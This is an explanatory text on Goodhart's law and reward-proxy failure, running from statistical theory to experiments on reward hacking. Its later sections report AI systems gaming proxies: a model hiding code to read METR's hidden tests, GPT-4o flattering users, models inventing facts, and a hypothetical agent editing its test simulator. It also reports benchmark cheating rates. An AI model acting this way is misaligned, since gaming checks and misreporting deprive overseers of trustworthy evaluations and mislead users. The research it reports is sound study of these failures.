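None of the four variants requires several values. Manheim and Garrabrant assume a single goal and a single metric, and note that several metrics behave similarly. The adversarial variant requires two parties with different goals, but each party could care about only one thing. The theorem on omitted attributes does require at least two attributes, because it concerns resources that move from one to another. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats that theorem as a formal version of the extremal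 variant.

### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call the regressional variant the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it will usually turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

*Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their illustration. Three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. If the options were traffic plans and their value was measured in minutes saved per trip, the city would expect the plan it chose to save 51 seconds a trip, when it would actually save nothing. With a hundred worthless plans, the city would expect to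 save 2.5 minutes, and with a million, nearly five.

The optimizer's curse causes less disappointment when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper, replaced some of their simulated figures but kept this finding.

The problem is worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth 10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2, and five worth −20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one worth −20 about nine times in ten.

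The usual remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a view of how good such options normally are and moves each estimate towards it, adjusting the noisiest estimates most. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's article and a similar one from the following year both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the options themselves to help estimate what is normal. An objection on Arbital is that this works only if the starting view and the estimates of noise are accurate, and a wide enough search will find cases where they aren't.

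### Why heavy tails matter

How much of a high reading is error depends on how the errors are distributed. Write the reading as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is the error, and measure both from their averages. If G and X are independent and normal, a reading of *m* predicts a goal of

*m* × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of X).

If the goal and the error have equal variances, a proxy reading of 4 therefore predicts an expected value of 2 for the goal, and error accounts for the other 2. If the error had twice the goal's standard deviation, the same reading would predict an expected value of only 0.8 for the goal.

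Selection still helps in this case. If the true value and the error each have a variance of 1, a plan with a reading of 4 has only about a 1 in 430 chance of being worse than average. Arbital credits Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest reading remains the best strategy. However many plans the city compares, the winner's expected advantage over an average plan is 71 per cent of what it would be with a perfect measure.

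The result is different if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The table compares a normally distributed error with a heavy-tailed one of the same variance. For the heavy-tailed error, the chance of a value above *x* eventually falls as 1/*x*³. The goal is normally distributed in both cases.

| Proxy reading | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
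|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

At a reading of 2, the heavy-tailed proxy is the better guide because most of its errors are small. Beyond a reading of about 3, higher readings predict worse plans. A plan 20 standard deviations better than average effectively never occurs, but an error that large occurs about once in 38,000 plans. A reading of 20 is therefore nearly all error, and the expected goal value falls back to zero, the average over all plans. On average, choosing such a plan is no better or worse for the city than choosing one at random.

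### Weak and strong laws for independent errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved general results about whether a measure and its goal are still correlated among only the options with the highest readings. They write the measure as the goal plus an error, and in all but one of their theorems the error is independent of the goal.

Under the weak form of Goodhart's law, optimising the proxy past some point neither raises nor lowers the expected goal. This form holds when the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, in which case the expected goal levels off once the proxy passes 1. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that however large an error already is, the expected amount still to come is the same. A proxy value further above 1 therefore gives no more information about the goal. If the average error is 0.1, the expected goal settles at about 0.9.

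If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation also disappears, but extremely slowly. By their rule of thumb, a measure with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal stays useful until selection is as strict as picking one option in 50 billion.

When errors follow a power law, the correlation between the proxy and the true goal turns negative among the highest readings. This is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong version of Goodhart's law. A poor plan needs a larger error than a good plan to get into the top group, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it. The highest readings in the group therefore tend to belong to the poorer plans. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent of options even if the overall correlation is 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely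 would require a correlation of 0.99995.

If the goal is bounded and the proxy has independent power-law errors, the expected value of the goal first rises as optimisation increases, then falls sharply to the level it had without optimisation, but no lower.

Heavy tails can also help the optimiser. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest readings approaches 1. In a city where a few plans are vastly better than the rest and the sensors never err by much, the highest readings would mostly come from plans that really are that good.

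El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy-tailed errors often come from feedback between an algorithm and the people who use it. They simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to like whatever it has already shown. The measure underestimated this effect but had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Of the 100,000 settings they tried, the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with a maximum of 56,539. They don't claim this toy example proves much about real recommenders.

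### When the error depends on the goal

These results depend heavily on the independence assumption, but errors in real measurements often depend on what is being measured. The road sensor that registers a standing queue as an empty road, for example, makes its largest errors on the plans that cause gridlock.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal in only one theorem. In it, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. The highest proxy scores then come from the worst options, and the expected goal falls without limit as the proxy is optimised harder. An engineer who checked only the mean and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

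In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence more systematically. They introduce their model with the goal equal to the proxy plus a discrepancy, but their results use the earlier form, where the proxy equals the goal plus a discrepancy. Independence means something different in each form. If the discrepancy averages zero and is independent of the proxy, a proxy reading of 4 predicts a goal of 4. If it is independent of the goal instead, the same reading predicts a goal of 2 under the normal assumptions above.

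Their first result lets a normal goal and a normal error have any covariance *c*. If the goal has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and *a* is greater than *b*, then selecting readings above a high threshold *m* gives an expected goal of about

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

This grows without limit as *m* rises, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options goes to zero. In this case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call *benign*, the proxy becomes nearly useless for ranking the selected options, but all of them are excellent.

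The condition on the variances is important. If *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *c* is −1.5, the formula's multiplier is −0.25, so a proxy reading of 4 predicts a goal value of −1 and selection does harm. But this proxy was negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and anyone who checked would have rejected it. When the goal and the error are jointly normal, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with its goal never becomes harmful under selection, however the two depend on each other.

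In the second result, the goal is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, the error has a power-law tail, and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, so optimising is worse than picking at random. In this example, a lighter tail on the error makes the fall faster. One constructed case can't show how common such dependence is, but it shows that the dependence matters as well as the heaviness of the tail.

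### A penalty for departing from the original model

When companies train a language model against a reward model, they often try to contain its errors by keeping the new model close to the old one. The training maximises

average reward − β × D,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and D is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the old. If the old model gives an answer *x* with probability Q(*x*) and the new one gives it with probability P(*x*), then D is the sum of P(*x*) × log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)) over all answers. The hope is that the reward model's errors stay small as long as D does.

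Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if rewards have a heavy tail, keeping a new model's divergence from the old one small does not limit its average reward. Suppose the chance that the old model's answer earns a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. A new model could answer as before 99 per cent of the time and give answers scoring above 1,000 the other 1 per cent. That adds about 15 to the average reward, with a divergence of about 0.15. If the new model instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average rises just as much, but the divergence is only about 0.0003.

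The new model can get arbitrarily high reward for almost no penalty by giving ever rarer and more extreme answers. This isn't possible with a light tail. If the chance of a reward above *t* falls as e^−*t*, either version of this strategy requires a divergence of about 10.

If true utility is light-tailed and only the errors make the reward heavy-tailed, a model whose divergence from the old model is near zero has about the same true utility as the old model, however high its reward. This holds whether or not error and utility are independent. Kwa and colleagues call it *catastrophic Goodhart*, but the name overstates the result, since the outcome is no worse than not optimising. They also have an encouraging result, that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then utility rises without limit as the penalty shrinks.

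The theorem about heavy tails proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed β is more likely to raise both reward and divergence, which could leave room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence to a fixed target. In a simple version of this case, a model can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once rewards are large, the most efficient way to raise them further within the same divergence is to make the exploits more extreme and let quality fall.

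Capping the reward prevents this, but a cap can also be a mistake. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

The researchers sampled scores from two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see whether the scores had heavy tails. The tails looked light in most tests and ambiguous in one, where the larger model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but using the highest-scoring string 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. They couldn't search every possible string, and both models are small by current standards.

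However, experiments have found that training too hard against a reward model lowers true performance, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent. Answers that fool the reward model may also have features that people dislike. Better searches might also find heavy tails that earlier ones missed.

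Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a slight dependence between error and true utility is enough to stop utility improving. Suppose true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. For options within one standard deviation of average, the measurement error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for all other options the measurement is perfect. An accurately measured option must be ten standard deviations above average to get a reading of 10, whereas an option within one standard deviation of average can get there with an error of 4.5 standard deviations. Almost every extreme reading therefore comes from an option near the average. Kwa and colleagues say expected true utility approaches 0 as the reading rises, but a direct calculation gives 1. Either way, utility stops improving even though every error is light-tailed and averages zero.

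In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David use the tail results to argue that developers can't tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, because the gap between what developers want and what a trained system pursues has no known mathematical form. They seem right that developers can't guarantee where that point lies. They also think the harmful case is plausibly the default, because the favourable cases need narrow conditions. But the harmful cases need conditions too, on the tails or on the dependence, and not knowing which conditions hold is no evidence for either.

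### What a safe fixed objective would have to specify

The tail results take the errors in a proxy as given. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much a designer would have to specify about the goal to keep those errors from being disastrous.

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. An outcome is a complete record of what happens, such as every request and log entry that a coding agent will ever see. The designer's true reward gives each outcome a score between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy reward that the designer fixed in advance, learns how the environment works, and then chooses whatever behaviour gives the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they score only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about.

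The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. *Contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from behaviour chosen with no information about the environment or the goal. An example is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. *Primordial value* is the best expected true reward from fully optimising a target chosen with no information. An example is a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to match an arbitrary pattern.

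Marklund and colleagues assume that contemporary value is well above zero and primordial value is close to zero. They set a safety threshold between the two and count any value below it as catastrophic.

Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits about the true reward that a proxy must carry to keep the expected result above the threshold. Let *s* be the threshold, and let *b* be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that baseline. Let *p* be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The number of bits is at least

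(1/*p*) × [*s* log₂(*s*/*b*) + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*))].

The bracketed part reflects how hard it is to pick out a single good outcome. The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the environment will allow. A proxy that singles out one good outcome helps little if the agent can't reach that outcome, since the agent will then pursue whatever else scores well. The designer in effect has to supply a long list of alternatives.

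Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both actions, but there would be too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

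### Testing the assumptions

Those enormous numbers depend on the values put into the theorem's formula. With *s* at 0.5, *b* at 0.01 and *p* at one in a billion, it gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is a modest amount of training data. To need a terabyte for each outcome, *b* would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Such a small value isn't absurd, since nearly every possible terabyte of log entries is gibberish. The practical conclusion therefore depends on how worthless the results of arbitrary optimisation are, which nobody has measured.

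The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. An agent that learns one blackout is bad could then infer nothing about a blackout that starts a second later. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. The agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and *p* becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in the chosen group.

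Marklund and colleagues argue that generalising in this way barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. In the extreme case, where every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, *p* doesn't change. Suppose instead that a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and the factor 1/*p* drops from 1,000 to about 1.6. Real groups presumably fall between these cases. For a group as broad as "the lights stay on", a competent agent could probably achieve at least one of its outcomes under almost any conditions.

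The theorem also assumes that what the designer values is unrelated to which outcomes the environment makes attainable. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because the world people live in partly shapes what they want. The theorem also requires the agent to optimise a fixed proxy fully. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. They leave open when such a system would be safe.

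Random behaviour is safe in the model because of the assumed gap between the baselines. Someone who acts at random rarely finds the precise sequence of steps that would wreck a power grid, while a capable optimiser can carry out such a sequence if the proxy rewards it. This reasoning is convincing for the coding agent, since a random change to the software is unlikely to pass review. It is less convincing for a machine with direct control and no one checking its actions. For example, a traffic controller that set its lights at random would soon show green in every direction at once.

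## Experiments with AI systems trained on proxies

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested how proxies fail by training neural networks in simulations where they could compute both the proxy and the true reward. They compared the two scores as the networks became more capable.

One simulation has cars joining a highway from a slip road. Most follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get close to the car in front. A neural network controls the rest. It receives the position and speed of each of its own cars and of the cars just ahead and behind, and sets how hard its cars accelerate or brake. The goal is short commutes, but the network's reward is average speed.

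Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. This raised the average speed, as in the earlier example of 90 moving cars and ten waiting ones, but made the average commute much longer. When the researchers later needed a network that drove acceptably to compare others with, they chose one with a single hidden layer of four units.

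### Nine proxies in four settings

The other settings were a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river. The researchers wrote nine proxies in all. They varied the number of parameters in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

| Setting | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden shift |
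|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
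| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of total cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five cases. In four of them it fell suddenly, because networks above a certain size adopted a different strategy, such as no longer merging. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks and extended the trend would have had little warning of the drop.

Factors other than model size also affected the true reward. When the researchers let a neural network controlling traffic adjust acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. In the COVID experiment, more testing gave the network better information and had a similar but smaller effect.

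Whether these results count as harm depends on the true reward, which the researchers also wrote. In the COVID simulation, larger networks brought in restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored lower on the true reward because strict rules are unpopular when hospitals look quiet, but some people would call this good policy. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the health risk further but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more. Patients might prefer or reject that treatment depending on how much they could afford.

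### Why four proxies did no harm

Pan and colleagues suggest that the harmless proxies were more closely correlated with the true reward. They measured the correlation over 30 simulated runs, early in training and again when the proxy was at its highest. Pairs of proxy and true reward with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking, and negatively correlated pairs showed the most. True reward also fell in some pairs whose correlation was positive but not very high.

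The kind of fault in a proxy may also matter. Only one of the four proxies that covered the right attributes with the wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the five that used a different quantity or measured too narrowly. Nine cases that the researchers constructed themselves can't establish a general rule, but the pattern fits Neth's example of happiness and beauty, where giving beauty a rough weight did much less damage than leaving it out.

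In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, and the proxy and true rewards rose together. With the other Riverraid proxy, larger networks did no worse, but when the researchers trained a network for longer, true reward rose at first and then fell.

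Some of the networks trained to avoid shooting also learned to use a bug that holds the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. They scored highly for surviving peacefully without flying anywhere. This is a *loophole*, a way to raise the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A designer can close a loophole like this by fixing the bug, without measuring anything new. The COVID proxy failed by *omission*. Its measures of health and restrictions were sound, and the network really did well on both, but it gave up a value that the proxy left out.

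Parking cars on the slip road is closer to a case of the proxy omitting something that matters. Traffic did move faster on average, but the proxy barely counted the time lost by passengers in the parked cars.

### A large model in place of human judges

A simulation can compute the true reward automatically. For a language model's answers, the nearest equivalent is human judgement, which is expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a large reward model in place of people.

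This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers were really getting better.

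They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, has the language model write *n* answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As their measure of optimisation pressure they used *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the original model's behaviour and the optimised model's. The gold score fitted these curves well:

- Best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
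- Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. If the curves keep these shapes at larger distances, the gold score under best-of-*n* returns to its starting level at twice the distance at which it peaks. Under reinforcement learning, it does so at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. Beyond these points, optimisation would leave the answers worse than no optimisation, as the strong claim about Goodhart's law predicts.

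The researchers chose the formula for best-of-*n* after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. It still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the original results alone. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons did better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size were only slightly better than chance.

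Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model wrote better answers before optimisation and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks did more harm. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both models could already write competent answers. In the traffic simulation, a network had to learn how to drive, and a larger one could find strategies that a smaller one missed.

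Since normal, independent errors can't make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. The researchers didn't think their models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

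The gold model could score tens of thousands of answers to each question consistently, which human raters could hardly have done. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about what happens when a proxy imperfectly learns someone's judgements, but none about whether those judgements reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model that copied those raters' judgements would have given it a high score too. The experiment also can't detect the loss of a value that has no effect on the gold model's scores.

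### Newer tests of the rise and fall

Later researchers have found the same pattern with other training methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. A model trained on medical questions reached its highest gold score, 31.2 per cent, about 240 steps into training. Its proxy score kept rising, to 72 per cent, but its gold score had fallen by step 600. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports similar declines in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

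An imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily produce a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues that identifies conditions for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids the uncertainty about gold models by using legal questions with known answers. After training on a proxy, a model's accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only four right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers also cited more sources, used more legal jargon and were on average 86 words longer. In a smaller test, accuracy dropped from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, so stopping halfway would have been far too late to prevent the drop.

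More training data improves a proxy, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. That peak score rose linearly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons.

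On this curve, a second improvement as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy's results almost as well and would lower that figure to 150 million, still 500 times the largest dataset used. Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. More comparisons help the optimiser pick the best of more answers, but the best of many normal draws improves very little as more are added. The researchers selected among answers from a fixed model and left tests with human preferences and further training to others.

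Reward models also vary in how often they score a bad answer above a good one. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with up to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit a weakness. The models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On an attack called hedge stripping, one model scored the good answer higher only 21 per cent of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack, so the benefit of size that Gao and colleagues found within one family of models may not hold across families.

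### Two reward models that didn't check facts

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent experiment on an omitted value in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small Qwen and Llama language models against Qwen and Llama reward models that were equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. They used the average of two larger reward models as their gold score.

Over 600 steps, between 41 and 66 per cent of the improvement in the proxy had no matching improvement in the gold score. The gold score levelled off and hardly fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the original model. When they loosened the penalty in one exploratory run, the gold score fell further, though still by only 0.067 standard deviations.

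Each model then received 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. An honest answer to any of the second set would be that the model can't verify that the thing exists.

| Language model | Reward model | Correct on factual questions | No answer to factual questions | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before this training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
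| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before this training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model checked whether an answer was true, and models trained against either one became less accurate. The Qwen reward model scored confident details higher than honest uncertainty, so models trained against it made things up even more often. The Llama reward model favoured signs of diligence, and models trained against it learned to avoid the question instead, typically by explaining how to look up the answer.

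One bad behaviour, agreeing with a wrong answer suggested by the user, was about as common in the models after training as before. Both reward models gave roughly the same score whether or not the language model agreed with the mistake, so agreeing more often would have done little to raise the score. This matches the theory of omitted attributes, in which an optimiser gives up a value only if doing so improves the proxy.

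The results also show that a gold score can miss a large loss of accuracy. The Llama model trained against the Llama reward model went from 35 per cent correct to 2 per cent, while its gold score stopped rising but did not fall. Wang and colleagues computed that score on general prompts that seldom tested for this kind of failure. The models had 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about leading systems, but the same gap in coverage could hide a similar loss in a larger model.

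### Flattery in GPT-4o

Something similar happened in 2025 with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 April OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April the company had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it started restoring the old version.

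OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so their ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

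For example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point lower than a candid one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. With either new signal alone, the candid answer still wins by 0.4 points, so a company that tested each signal separately would approve both. With both signals added, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

The reward still included a signal that discouraged flattery, so the training failure was that this signal had too little weight. The checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

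Those users may have been right about what they enjoyed. Part of the problem was that each rating covered one answer, while the effects of flattery build up over many conversations. OpenAI admitted in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison's post of the same title). It also wrote that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

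The episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders can't retrain the model without the thumbs-up signal. But OpenAI had access to the reward signals and test results, and its account reflects badly on the company.

### Cheating on METR's tests

The best-known case from 2026 involves a loophole. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete in 50% of attempts. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

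In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

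The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as the same as working it out. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

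METR wanted to know whether the model could do the task, and the model found ways to pass without doing it, so the problem wasn't a value missing from the score. This is close to Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, since the test no longer distinguished a model with a horizon of half a day from one with a horizon of several weeks. The case doesn't show which part of training produced the behaviour, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

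METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models' abilities in AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so this gap may be a milder effect of training on what is easy to score, in which the neglected abilities improve more slowly rather than getting worse.

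### How often current models exploit loopholes

Developers and outside groups now measure reward hacking directly. One method is to give a model a coding problem with no honest solution and see whether it cheats or says it can't solve it. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 per cent of such problems, and on 20 per cent when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, were 45 and 37.5 per cent respectively. Discouraging cheating didn't always help. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, it lowered the newer model's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, but the older model's rate rose from 24 to 31.6 per cent.

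A comparison between two related models gives some evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models that use software tools and found exploit rates from zero, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of only 0.6 per cent, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). This evidence comes from only one pair of models on one benchmark. The Claude results show that extensive training doesn't always produce frequent cheating on a given test.

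CheatBench, a benchmark published in autumn 2026 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, still found large differences between developers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a cheating probability of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75 per cent for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 per cent for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's creators, said his team first noticed the problem in tests of freelance work, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

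Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a different test with 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, compared with 11 per cent on CheatBench. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions.

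The tests that found rates of 4.1 and 11 per cent could both be right, because a rate depends on how easy the loopholes are to find, how many chances the model gets and what the testers count as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's behaviour with one kind of loophole didn't predict its behaviour with another. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore advises against pooling rates from different tests. Because the two tests also differ, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent can't show that OpenAI has fixed the behaviour METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol.

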